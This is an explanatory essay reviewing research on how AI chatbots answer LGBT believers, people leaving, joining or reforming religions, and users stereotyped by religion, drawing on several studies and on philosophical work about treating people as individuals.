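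In place of the missing support, the chatbots gave more descriptions of religious teaching, general remarks about how background shapes opinion, and calls to respect different views. Explicit support for anti-gay opinions stayed below 2 percent of the words in every condition. ChatGPT tended to point out to Orthodox Christians that believers disagree among themselves, while with conservative Muslims it more often said that opinions differ between cultures and religions and deserve respect. A gay believer would find the first kind of answer more useful, because it acknowledges that people within his religion hold different views.

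In all 800 prompts, however, the simulated user voices the prejudice. The study shows how the chatbots responded to a believer who disapproved of gay people, but it did not directly test their advice to a gay believer. Some of the reduction in support may have been tactful, since a religious user might stop reading an answer that began by contradicting him. A gay Muslim asking for help would also tell the chatbot that he is gay, which the user in these prompts never did. His religion might still reduce the support he got, since models in the experiments on incongruous personas were less likely to express a stated view when the group label suggested the opposite one.

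Vicsek and colleagues also quote a January 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected future versions of ChatGPT to adapt more to users' values and countries. He ruled out letting the model say that gay people should be killed, but he thought it should be able to say other things about gay people that he didn't believe and people in a different culture might. He was describing a plan, and the study can't show whether companies had already tuned their chatbots in this way.

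### Advice to gay teenagers in 2023

Lissak, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined a situation closer to a dissenter's in *The Colorful Future of LLMs*. In July 2023, they wrote to ChatGPT as queer teenagers asking for advice. In their main example, a girl says she is attracted to women and asks whether that is okay. ChatGPT says it absolutely is. She then adds that she is a teenager, and next that she is ultra-Orthodox, a member of a strictly observant Jewish community. ChatGPT now suggests that she talk to a trusted rabbi, counselor or religious leader experienced in such matters.

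Lissak and colleagues warn that in the girl's community, a rabbi with such experience may well recommend conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation. They cite research linking the therapy to low self-esteem, chronic unhappiness in relationships and suicide. She would also have revealed her secret to someone in authority who may know her parents.

This advice combines the two errors. It assumes that a religious girl should consult a religious authority, and that this authority will respond as a liberal American clergyman might. ChatGPT did specify that the person should be sensitive and understanding, and it mentioned organizations for LGBT people in religious communities. But it named none of them, and she can hardly find out which rabbi is understanding without giving herself away. When she put all the details in one message, ChatGPT no longer suggested a rabbi.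 It repeated its encouragement and added a paragraph about how cultures and religions differ, without saying anything about hers.

In another chat, a 15-year-old boy who says he is from Afghanistan asks whether to tell his friends at school about his sexual orientation. ChatGPT suggests that he might start by confiding in a close friend, though he couldn't control whom that friend told. It never mentions that gay people in Afghanistan can face the death penalty. It does advise him to put his well-being first, but that is little help to a boy who doesn't know how much he is risking.

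A third chat shows that ChatGPT could be careful if it had the facts. A 16-year-old lesbian wants to come out to her older brother, and ChatGPT gives her five steps and wishes her luck. In a second version, she adds that her brother hates gay people and wants to kill them. ChatGPT then says that telling him might not be safe and suggests that she look for support elsewhere. The second answer is sound, but she gets it only because she mentions the danger. ChatGPT could have asked how her brother feels about gay people before giving her the five steps.

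Lissak and colleagues also had native speakers translate their questions into Hebrew, Russian and Arabic, expecting less supportive answers. They noticed no real difference from the answers in English. Asking in a language common in conservative countries didn't make ChatGPT disapproving, but it apparently didn't make its advice more cautious.

To measure the quality of such answers, the researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum for LGBT teenagers. Three queer evaluators rated replies to 80 of the posts on ten questions, two of which appear in the table. A "yes" counted as 1, a "partially" as 0.5 and anything else as 0.

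| Source of the reply | Considers personal and cultural circumstances | Gives safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular Reddit comment | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Bard | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT with detailed instructions | 0.40 | 0.91 |

ChatGPT scored well on safety although it mostly neglected the writer's circumstances, which is odd because whether advice is safe depends on those circumstances. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) contains rating criteria under the same headings, covering whether advice respects the writer's pace and considers sociocultural risks. But an evaluator can judge only the risks that a post reveals. If the girl with the hostile brother had posted her first question on Reddit, an evaluator might have given the five steps full marks.

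The detailed instructions told ChatGPT, among other things, to ask about the writer's family, culture and religion, and to name specific organizations. They improved most of its scores, but its score for pointing the writer to supportive people fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Lissak and colleagues found that, with these instructions, ChatGPT tended to continue the conversation instead of sending the writer elsewhere. When a scale rates one reply at a time, a chatbot can therefore score lower for asking the question that would have made its advice safe.

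*Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 LGBT people and 13 others about using chatbots for mental health support. The LGBT participants often lacked support in their own lives, and some used chatbots to rehearse coming out or dating. Rehearsing suits people who are still hiding because it doesn't commit them to having the conversation. But the LGBT participants found the chatbots' answers too general, and Ma and colleagues warn that following some suggestions, such as coming out to unsupportive parents, could endanger users.

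Cirucci, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally responsive communication in generative AI*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They sent GPT-3.5 100 requests for advice on coming out, varying the user's identity slightly, and found that the answers largely followed best practice. The problems they noted were in how some answers described the user or the person the user planned to tell. Both findings can be right, because an answer can explain well how to come out and still be bad advice for someone who would lose his home by doing it.

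### What newer studies cover

These experiments and interviews all predate today's models, and we know of no 2025 or 2026 test of the same situations. We therefore don't know whether a current assistant would warn the Afghan boy or ask the girl about her brother. In the closest recent work, described by Northeastern University (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama questions about trans issues from the website Quora. They were surprised that most of the answers were not transphobic, but they thought this result hid subtler problems. Supportive models make the second error, so a supportive attitude alone wouldn't protect a trans teenager in a strict family.

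*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) ran a related test on nine newer models, using 2,364 multiple-choice questions based on the American medical licensing exam. The researchers inserted a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, which was not meant to affect the correct answer. The table shows the change in the models' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original questions.

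| Description added | Average of nine models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Homosexual | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Catholic | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Muslim | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Atheist | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Homosexual and Catholic | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Homosexual and Muslim | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Homosexual and atheist | −2.8 | −1.5 |

The first row shows that almost any irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy somewhat. Calling the patient homosexual lowered it by about 1.5 points more than that on average, but only about half a point for GPT-5.1, which answered 89 percent of the original questions correctly.

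Testoni and Calixto emphasize that combining sexual orientation with religion often does more harm than either does alone. Their figures support this for some models, but not in general. On average, the models did slightly better with gay Muslim patients than with patients described only as gay. Only one of the nine models had a larger loss in performance for gay Muslim patients than its losses for "gay" and "Muslim" added together.

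When GPT-5.1 had to answer in its own words, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points for homosexual patients and by 0.6 for heterosexual ones. In one case, a patient's kidneys were failing because of cirrhosis, a liver disease. When the text described the patient as homosexual, GPT-5.1 confidently attributed the kidney failure to HIV, which nothing else in the case suggested. HIV is more common among gay men, and the model seems to have given this fact about the group more weight than the evidence about the patient. These were exam questions, and the results may not apply to advice about faith or family, but they show that mentioning sexual orientation could still distort a fairly recent model's answers.

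### Keeping both faith and sexuality

Both errors leave out people who want to keep both their religion and their sexuality. Lissak and colleagues begin their paper with a Reddit post by a 13-year-old bisexual Christian boy who had nobody else to tell and found it liberating to come out to ChatGPT.

In the interview *It's there when people aren't* (Groos, June 2026), researcher Will Liem describes a bisexual Muslim in the group of 20 to 30 LGBT teenagers he works with. The teenager wanted to know how to be both, but expected a backlash if he asked people he knew. He tried Reddit, where the replies were harsh. ChatGPT gave him basically the same answers more gently, and Liem thinks this helped the teenager come to terms with a difficult reality.

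Liem was retelling the story and didn't say what the answers were, so it is hard to judge whether the gentler tone was an improvement. It was if the answers described the way many Muslims would react, but if they said that nobody can be both bisexual and a good Muslim, the tone made the first error more persuasive. Liem also worries that chatbots tend to converge on one answer, so that teenagers feel they must settle questions they could leave open. On the social network Tumblr, he had come across a hundred ways of being queer.

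Suppose a 17-year-old writes that he is bisexual, prays every day and has no intention of giving up either, and asks whether he can be a good Muslim. A good assistant would accept both and not ask him to choose. It would then explain that established teaching forbids sex between men, that many scholars distinguish attraction from acts, and that a minority of Muslim writers read the texts differently. The first point could help prepare him for what his imam would say, and the last would let him know that other Muslims have found ways to live as he hopes to.

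Some gay believers accept the traditional teaching and want to live without a partner. An assistant that treated this as self-hatred would wrongly replace the user's values with those of a more liberal society. The assistant can help such a user find friends, a role in his congregation and an answer for relatives who ask when he will marry. But if he asks for therapy to make him straight, the assistant should tell him about the harms researchers have linked to such therapy.

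Users may also want different kinds of help at different times. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) presents Queerbot, a chatbot for LGBT people in Taiwan that asks users to describe their own experiences, preferences and stances. After reading something hurtful, they can choose whether it comforts them, discusses the social and political background, or helps them write a reply. The 17-year-old might want comfort one evening, to discuss theology the next, and later help replying to an uncle's joke about gay people.

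Many LGBT people avoid chatbots altogether. Groos helped to survey 2,400 young people, and 34 percent of the LGBT respondents avoided AI because of their values, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller survey to compare 60 LGBT people with 13 others. The LGBT participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation, although some thought chatbots were less biased than the people they knew.

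The teenagers in Liem's group all wished for a person they could trust, and none wished for an app. An assistant could help the 17-year-old look for such a person without outing himself. It might first ask whether anyone else reads his phone and whether any of his relatives has ever spoken kindly about gay people. If he mentions an older cousin, it could suggest that he bring up a film with a gay character and see how she responds before he tells her anything about himself.

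## Users who leave, join or want to reform a religion

As with LGBT users, an assistant can fail someone who is thinking of leaving a religion either by treating their doubts as a problem to overcome or by cheering them on without mentioning what they could lose. Some evidence on both failures comes from the May 2026 experiment in which Israelsen and colleagues wrote to twenty models as lifelong members of one religion who felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts.

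Five of the six researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (often called the Mormon church). The sixth works at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the study. The researchers are part of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, which also includes researchers from Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish).

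### How the study worked

The researchers chose 14 religious identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shia, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. A person could move from each identity to any of the 13 others, which gives 182 possible changes. Each model answered one message about each change, which made 3,640 answers.

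GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). As a check, six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4 was within a point of their consensus 88 percent of the time. But the researchers had told GPT-5.4 that it was looking for bias, which may have affected its ratings.

Let $J_r$ be the average rating of a model's answers to people who want to join religion $r$, and $L_r$ the average for people who want to leave it. With $R = 14$ religions and a midpoint of $m = 4$ on the scale,

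$$\text{Supportiveness} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(J_r + L_r - 2m), \qquad \text{Asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|J_r - L_r|$$

If a model's answers average 5.5 for people joining a religion and 3.5 for people leaving it, that religion adds 1 to the sum behind supportiveness and 2 to the sum behind asymmetry. A model whose answers averaged 6 for every change would score 4 for supportiveness and 0 for asymmetry. Israelsen and colleagues consider it coherent for a model to encourage every change of religion or to urge caution about every one, but they object to a model that encourages changes involving some religions and urges caution about changes involving others.

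### What the models encouraged

All twenty models were more encouraging about joining the Catholic Church than about leaving it, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses. They agreed much less about other religions. Buddhism was roughly even on average, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it. So the average across models may not describe the assistant a particular person is using.

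Anthropic's models discouraged change on average, and all the others encouraged it. Grok 4.20's answers varied by far the most with the direction of the change. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that he didn't need to abandon Catholicism to meditate, and warned him against "spiritual tourism". It suggested to a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction might be "what Christians call grace". GPT-5.4 rated the first answer 2 and the second 7.

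The models could also respond differently to the same person. When an agnostic felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, Sonnet 4.6 warned that leaving the church later could have high social costs. DeepSeek v3.1 replied as though it were a member of the church and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn.

Atheism is among the identities that models favour least. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model supported joining were 17 percent lower for atheism, and the odds that it supported leaving were 103 percent higher. (Doubling the odds does not double the probability. If models supported half of the people leaving Catholicism, they would support about two thirds of those leaving atheism.) For Jehovah's Witnesses, the odds were 67 percent lower for joining and 58 percent higher for leaving, again compared with Catholicism.

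The models' answers tended to support both joining and leaving atheism and agnosticism, but supported leaving more. Premier Christian News reports that about 45 percent of all answers gave some form of positive endorsement, compared with 70 percent for agnosticism. On average, someone losing their faith would probably have found the answers fairly sympathetic.

The measure is relative because every change counts once as joining and once as leaving, so the differences between $J_r$ and $L_r$ add up to zero across the 14 religions. Suppose a model rates every change 5 except becoming a Jehovah's Witness, which it rates 2. Each of the other 13 religions then has a joining average of 5 and a leaving average of about 4.8, since one of the 13 ways to leave is to become a Witness. The model would appear to favour all 13 slightly, even though only its ratings for joining the Witnesses differ from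 the rest.

### Replies to people who wanted to leave

The averages for leaving a religion give equal weight to every destination, but people don't choose them equally often. According to Pew Research Center, most people who have left Islam either have no religion or are now Christian. For them, a model's answer to a Muslim drawn to atheism matters much more than its answer to a Muslim drawn to Sikhism.

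Israelsen and colleagues published excerpts from some of the answers. The table shows six answers to people thinking of leaving a religion, with GPT-5.4's rating and the average of the six human ratings.

| Change | Model | GPT-5.4's rating | Human rating | What the model suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni Muslim to atheist | Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 3.5 | Talking to a trusted person or a religious scholar |
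| Catholic to agnostic | Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 3.2 | Exploring doubts through prayer, scripture and spiritual leaders |
| Latter-day Saint to Buddhist | DeepSeek v3.1 | 2 | 3.5 | Learning from Buddhism without leaving the church |
| Latter-day Saint to Sikh | DeepSeek v3.1 | 3 | 3.8 | Speaking with leaders or members of both religions |
| Jewish to atheist | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4.2 | Taking time, and keeping the Jewish heritage |
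| Buddhist to agnostic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 4.7 | Keeping mindfulness and accepting uncertainty |

These are single answers, so they can't show how often a model gives such advice. But in both replies, Llama treats the user as a believer with doubts. Prayer and scripture might help someone who wants to stay Catholic, but this user had said he was drawn to agnosticism. Advising a Muslim to discuss his atheism with a religious scholar repeats the mistake ChatGPT made in 2023, when it referred an ultra-Orthodox girl to a rabbi. Following that advice could put him in danger in a country that punishes people for leaving Islam.

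Gemini's replies suit people who want to leave a religion but keep parts of it. They are also hard to rate, because it is unclear whether suggesting that someone combine two traditions encourages them to change or to stay. GPT-5.4's ratings differed more from the human raters' on Gemini's replies than on any other model's.

### Should every change get the same answer?

Suppose one user is a mainline Protestant in Ohio who feels drawn to Buddhism, and her parents would be mildly surprised if she converted. Another is a Sunni Muslim who feels drawn to atheism, and his brothers have threatened a cousin who described feeling the same way. An assistant that encouraged both users equally would treat their religions alike but neglect the Muslim user's safety.

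The seven-point scale can't separate a warning about danger from disapproval of the decision. When Israelsen and colleagues reviewed the answers, they found that the least supportive ones were more likely to mention downsides and social consequences. An answer that warned the Muslim user about his brothers could therefore get a low rating and count as evidence that the model discourages people from leaving Islam, while an answer that wished him well and left out the danger would look more neutral.

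Israelsen and colleagues note that some asymmetries may not be bias, since models may be responding to how much a religion demands, how it affects family life, or whether it accepts new members. Press coverage was less careful, as in Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026). David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, went further than the paper in an interview with Sinai and Synapses. He called the unevenness "not defensible" and said the goal should be zero bias, because one could list grievances against any religion.

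Real risks probably explain part of the result for Jehovah's Witnesses, but not all of it. Models that discouraged people from joining often mentioned shunning, the practice of cutting off former members, which is a fair warning to someone who might later change their mind. But shunning is a more immediate threat to a person who is about to leave, so a model that considered only shunning should be at least as cautious with them. Instead, the models generally encouraged people to leave. A model could reasonably conclude that leaving is worth the risk of being shunned, but that conclusion is partly a judgment about the religion.

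The study also partially tested whether fear of family conflict explains the pattern. The researchers reworded the prompt for three models and four identities (atheist, Catholic, Jehovah's Witness and Jewish), and in one version the user added that their family would support whatever they chose. This affected the ratings, but each religion stayed in roughly the same position relative to the others. The asymmetry should have shrunk considerably if fear of family conflict had caused most of it. The test is less informative about joining the Witnesses, because a convert whose family supports her could still be shunned by her new congregation later.

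Wingate suspects that the models learned their attitude from hostile commentary online. He says developers worked to remove antisemitism and hostility to Muslims from early models, but probably nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses. His guess is plausible, but some of the commentary presumably comes from former members, who know what someone about to leave needs to know. Training a model to say only pleasant things about every religion would make it less useful to people who want to leave one.

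A better standard would compare people who face the same costs. If $S(A \to B \mid c)$ is how encouraging a model is to someone moving from religion $A$ to religion $B$ at cost $c$, the requirement would be

$$S(A \to B \mid c) = S(B \to A \mid c)$$

An assistant could then be more cautious with a user who might lose his home than with one who won't, but it would have to treat a Catholic and a Jehovah's Witness alike if both expected their parents to stop speaking to them. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt what the user could lose and changing only the religion.

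In a real conversation, the assistant would have to ask what the user risks by leaving, including whether they depend on their family for money or housing and what happened to others who left.

The woman who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness may most need to know how the ways of leaving differ. Formally resigning normally leads to shunning, while members who gradually stop attending often keep some contact with their families. If she wants to keep seeing her mother, she should know this before she writes a letter of resignation. She may also want to meet other former members and find somewhere to go on the evenings she used to spend at meetings. The assistant can help with all of this without deciding whether her old religion is good or bad.

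### Believers who get secular answers

The consortium's companion study supports a different complaint, that assistants give religious people secular advice. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention religion when people ask about matters such as forgiveness, grief, marriage and addiction. They took most of their questions from real ChatGPT conversations and others from people in religious communities. None mentioned religion directly.

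The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark has 150 questions, and 27 models answered each of them once. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, however briefly. The average score was 0.084, so about 8 percent of the answers mentioned religion. The models often suggested a friend or a therapist but rarely a priest or an imam.

The researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person read ten questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Religious participants gave higher ratings, but people who weren't religious still gave moderate ones. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reports that on existential questions, 53 percent of people considered religion or ethics valuable to the discussion, while models offered a religious perspective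 3 percent of the time.

The gap is this large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The survey questions were about a conversation between two ordinary people, not one with a chatbot. People may also expect religion to come up without wanting it to. A man who has left his church, for example, may dread hearing his aunt mention prayer, as he expects she will, when he tells her about his divorce.

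Counting mentions of religion is a crude way to measure whether an answer helps a believer. In a presentation of the benchmark, CEFE-AI (2026) shows an answer about happiness that received the top score because it referred to Buddhism, which would be of little help to a Baptist. An answer to someone who regretted a year of mistakes counted as having no religious content, although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". Another question was "How old is the universe?", and GPT-5.4's answer of about 13.8 billion years would satisfy many believers.

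The paper is also inconsistent about where the omission is worst. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and meaning than on practical ones about grief or marriage. But in its main results, scores are higher for grief and lower for meaning and purpose. The 3 percent figure for existential questions fits the main results better.

Even with these problems, a rate as low as 8 percent suggests that religious users often get answers that leave out something they rely on. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave, so the omission may be an unintended result of training rather than a policy. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers want models to recognize when religious resources are relevant without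 assuming that a user wants them.

Wingate suggests that an assistant could end its answer by saying that there are also religious perspectives and offering to explore them. Most people who have left a religion could ignore such an offer, but they would find it harder to ignore an assistant that remembered their old religion and recommended its prayers. Deseret News quotes Wingate asking whether a model that knows a user is Buddhist will help him "be the best Buddhist you can be". That is a good aim if the user has said that he wants to practise Buddhism. If the system inferred his religion from his name or his mother's recipes, it would be treating him as a typical member of a group.

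The same caution applies to Wingate's main argument for mentioning religion, that chatbots can isolate people and a congregation might offer company. The consortium's presentation lists connecting people to their religious communities as one thing AI could do. Suggesting a congregation may be the best advice available for a lonely believer, but someone who has just left may be equally lonely and needs company from people who won't try to bring her back.

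### What reformers need

Neither study includes a user who wants to stay in a religion and change it. For example, a Catholic who supports ordaining women as priests may want help making her case at a parish meeting, not advice on whether to become a Protestant. She needs arguments that start from Catholic beliefs, because a secular argument for equality may be of little use there.

A Catholic woman who asks an assistant for arguments for ordaining women can find some in her own tradition. In his letter to the Romans, Paul calls a woman named Phoebe by a Greek word that can mean "deacon", and he praises another, Junia, in a phrase that many scholars read as counting her among the apostles. Opponents dispute both readings and cite Pope John Paul II's 1994 declaration that the church has no authority to ordain women as priests. The assistant should give her both the passages and the declaration,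 because the tradition includes more than official doctrine and she needs to be prepared for opponents who cite the declaration.

An assistant should also tell her how much support each position has and from whom. Most American Catholics agree with her about women priests, but most weekly Mass-goers do not, and the people at a parish meeting are probably closer to the weekly Mass-goers. The assistant can describe a minority reading as part of the tradition while making clear that the church's leaders do not accept it. Similarly, it can name the school of Islamic law behind a ruling.

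Models can bring up less familiar parts of a tradition when a question calls for them. When the Catholic asked about leaving to become a Buddhist, Grok tried to persuade him to stay by pointing him to the Desert Fathers, Carmelite prayer and the monk Thomas Merton. The same list would also have been useful to a Catholic who wanted her parish to offer more silent prayer.

How a user introduces herself may affect the answer she gets. According to *Secular bias, fake faith* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, the researcher Tim Hwang found that starting a prompt with "As a Christian" made one model use more religious words and more absolute ones, such as "always" and "never". This is a second-hand account of a single model. If the effect is real and widespread, a reformer who mentions her faith could get a more rigid version of that faith than a reformer who doesn't mention it.

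Efforts to make models more accurate about religion could also work against reformers, depending on who decides what is accurate. Deseret News reports that the consortium is asking leaders of different religions which questions and answers they want AI to get right. This makes sense for simple facts, such as what makes food kosher. One of the researchers, a rabbi, is tired of hearing the mistaken claim that kosher food is food a rabbi has blessed. But if leaders also write the expected answer to whether women may be ordained, a model that presents the reformers' case could score lower for it.

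Wingate recognizes part of this difficulty. He hopes models will represent each group as it would want to be portrayed, and he plans to test the quality of the advice they give to users whose religion they know. He expects that to be harder than counting mentions because people within a religion hold such different views. Reformers could grade some of the answers alongside clergy and ordinary members, with each group's scores reported separately. It would be a good sign if bishops and reformers each thought an answer about women's ordination described their own side fairly.

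Such an answer could help the woman who wants her mosque to admit women to its board. Her opponents may quote a report that Muhammad said a people who put a woman in charge would not prosper. Some Muslim writers reply that he was talking about a particular Persian queen, and others question the reliability of the man who passed it on. An assistant could give her the quotation and both replies, then play a sceptical board member so that she can practise answering.

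## When a group-based assumption wrongs the person

A woman asks an AI assistant to plan a dinner for colleagues. She has mentioned that she is Muslim, so the assistant assumes that she opposes alcohol and suggests mint lemonade. But she drinks wine and had meant to serve some. If 80 percent of Muslims in her country disapprove of drinking, the assistant's guess was a good one. She can correct it in a few seconds by asking for wine.

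She might still feel that the assistant treated her unfairly, not just that it guessed wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a complaint is justified and what exactly it is about. Most have written about people stereotyping other people, but their arguments can be tested on the case of her dinner.

### Treating people as individuals

People who object to a stereotype often ask to be treated as individuals. This demand would be absurd if it meant never judging anyone by their group. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects a stranger in an official-looking uniform to help her. The girl does nothing wrong by judging the stranger by the group they appear to belong to.

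Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Beeghly quotes, avoids this problem. Under this definition, we treat a person as an individual if we take account of all the relevant information we can reasonably get, including statistics. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalizations but bases the requirement on respect for autonomy. He sets two conditions. The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, when that evidence is relevant and available. The agency condition requires predicting her choices in a way that leaves her room to choose otherwise.

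The two accounts agree about some versions of the dinner and disagree about others.

| What the assistant does | Lippert-Rasmussen's definition | Eidelson's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out wine, knowing only that she is Muslim | Met, unless it should have asked her | Met, unless it should have asked her |
| Leaves out wine, although she once asked it which red goes with lamb | Not met | Not met |
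| Leaves out wine, although it has a survey in which most Muslims of her age drink | Not met | Met |
| Leaves out wine because it takes her upbringing to have settled the matter | Met, if it used all the information it had | Not met |

Her old question about lamb counts under both accounts because it is both relevant information and evidence of her choices. The survey is relevant too, but it isn't evidence of how she has shaped her own life, so on Eidelson's account ignoring it is careless rather than disrespectful. The last row covers assistants that essentialize by appealing to upbringing instead of biology. The agency condition also protects believers, because a woman who has thought about the rule and decided to keep it has used her autonomy as much as one who drinks. An assistant that attributed her abstinence to her parents would disrespect her.

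Whether the assistant should have asked depends on what counts as "reasonably" available. Beeghly notes that this varies with what someone would risk or give up to find out. Her main example is Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose staff in 1965 refused to serve anyone who looked queer. An employee might have lost his job for chatting with a teenager before deciding to throw him out. An assistant doesn't face that risk, so both accounts seem to require it to ask more questions than the employee, though answering them would take the user's time.

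Neither account supports ignoring religion. Eidelson (2020) criticizes the US Supreme Court's view that race-based inferences are disrespectful in themselves. He argues that in a society where race matters a great deal, a person's race affects which choices were open to her, so others may need to consider it to understand her character. Religion can work the same way. Drinking a first glass of wine may have been one of the harder decisions of the host's life, even if it would mean nothing to a winemaker's daughter.

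He also describes an applicant whom an employer or a bar association rejects because of an old criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. A former believer whom an assistant still treats as a member could make the same objection. The label was once true of her, but applying it now ignores her decision to leave the faith.

Beeghly argues that no account of this kind can explain every case of wrongful stereotyping. She imagines a man raised in a closed sect that taught him that gay people are "degenerate pedophiles", who thinks this of the protesters outside Dewey's when he sees them from a passing bus. He has no better information available to him, so he meets Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. If he believes the protesters chose to act as they do, he may also meet Eidelson's conditions. Under these accounts, he becomes easier to excuse the more sheltered his life has been.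 By the same logic, a language model trained only on rulings against alcohol would be easier to excuse than one trained on a wide range of Muslim writers.

Her other objection is that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition doesn't explain why the failure matters. Someone can fail to use all the available information about a cup in a cupboard without wronging the cup. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't consider the failure inherently wrong and judges discrimination by its harm. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals is only part of what is wrong in some cases, and that the complaint depends on more basic ones, such as disrespect or harm.

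That seems right about the dinner, where leaving out wine is a trivial mistake. But suppose the host asks whether she can take a sleeping tablet after the party, and the assistant omits the warning about alcohol because it assumes she doesn't drink. It is relying on the same evidence about her as before, but now the mistake could kill her. If the assistant inferred from her religion that she would disown a gay son, the main harm would be the insult.

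An assistant can also make things worse by keeping its guess after the user corrects it. Beeghly calls a view "diachronically stubborn" if it resists change over time, and suggests that the worst stereotyping may always involve such views. If the host asks for wine and the assistant gives her another menu with lemonade the following month, she has a stronger complaint than she had the first time.

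### Whether a belief alone can wrong someone

If the assistant saves a note that the host opposes alcohol, but the note never affects an answer, she has lost nothing, and it is unclear whether anyone has wronged her.

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, even if the evidence supports the belief and nobody acts on it. Her main character, a waiter named Spencer, cites real research in which black diners tipped less on average than white diners, and concludes that the black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu assumes for the sake of argument that he has read the research correctly and bears no ill will.

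Spencer's belief may wrong the diner even if it doesn't affect the service he gives. Basu describes a security guard who believes that a customer has stolen her handbag but lets her go because he hates his employer. The customer would still mind what he thinks of her. His belief can wrong her even if she never finds out, just as a man is wronged when his partner secretly cheats on him. Anyone who thinks that beliefs are too involuntary to wrong people should not blame the biased habits of mind behind them instead, since people control those habits even less.

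These arguments will not persuade someone who thinks Spencer has done nothing wrong, because Basu assumes that he has. She also does not settle which beliefs wrong the people they are about. That gap matters a great deal in the example of the host. Believing that a woman opposes alcohol doesn't accuse her of anything, but it could still hurt her if she broke with the rule after years of arguments at home.

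In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu proposes that a belief needs more evidence when it risks wronging someone. One way to write this is that evidence $e$ justifies a belief $B$ only if

$$P(B \mid e) \ge \tau(m)$$

where the threshold $\tau$ rises with the moral stakes $m$. A probability of 80 percent might then justify believing that the host would like lemonade, but not that she would disown her son.

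Evidentialists reply that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Georgi Gardiner defends this position in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), and argues that the moral status of such beliefs depends on the believer's wider understanding, for example whether he thinks the group is like this by nature. An evidentialist can also point out that Spencer's statistics don't justify believing outright that this diner will tip less, because an average difference between groups makes that only somewhat more likely.

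*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues, in reply to Basu and her co-author Mark Schroeder, that beliefs themselves do not wrong people. One of its examples is the belief that someone with a drinking problem has started drinking again. Several things may be wrong with such a belief, and the paper separates them from the question of whether the belief itself wrongs the person.

The two sides disagree less about how to design assistants than it seems. An evidentialist would prefer a note that the host "probably avoids alcohol" to one that she "opposes alcohol", because the first is accurate and the second leaves out the 20 percent of exceptions. Basu could also prefer the first note, because it presumes less about her. They would still differ where the evidence is overwhelming. If 99 percent of a community disapproved of drinking, an evidentialist could be nearly certain that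 any one member did, whereas Basu might think that some conclusions about that member need evidence from her own life.

It is also unclear whether language models have beliefs in the relevant sense. If they don't, a note that nobody reads and that doesn't affect any answer probably wrongs no one. Eidelson distinguishes acts that are disrespectful in themselves from acts that express disrespect because of how people conventionally read them. An answer such as "As a Muslim, you won't want wine" can still be disrespectful in the second way, even if the system that produced it has no beliefs.

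### Cultures as uniform wholes

Claiming that "Muslim culture" rejects something is different from reporting what a majority said in a survey. Several philosophers and political theorists object to such claims about culture because they present a culture as a single thing with a single view.

Uma Narayan argues in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) that powerful members of a community choose which changes count as a betrayal of its culture. They may accept new machines and clothes without comment, yet dismiss women's demands for equality as Western. An assistant that called drinking foreign to Muslim culture would similarly be taking sides. Islamic law has long forbidden wine, but wine is also a major theme of classical Arabic and Persian poetry. Abu Nuwas, who wrote in Baghdad around the year 800, is famous for his poems about it.

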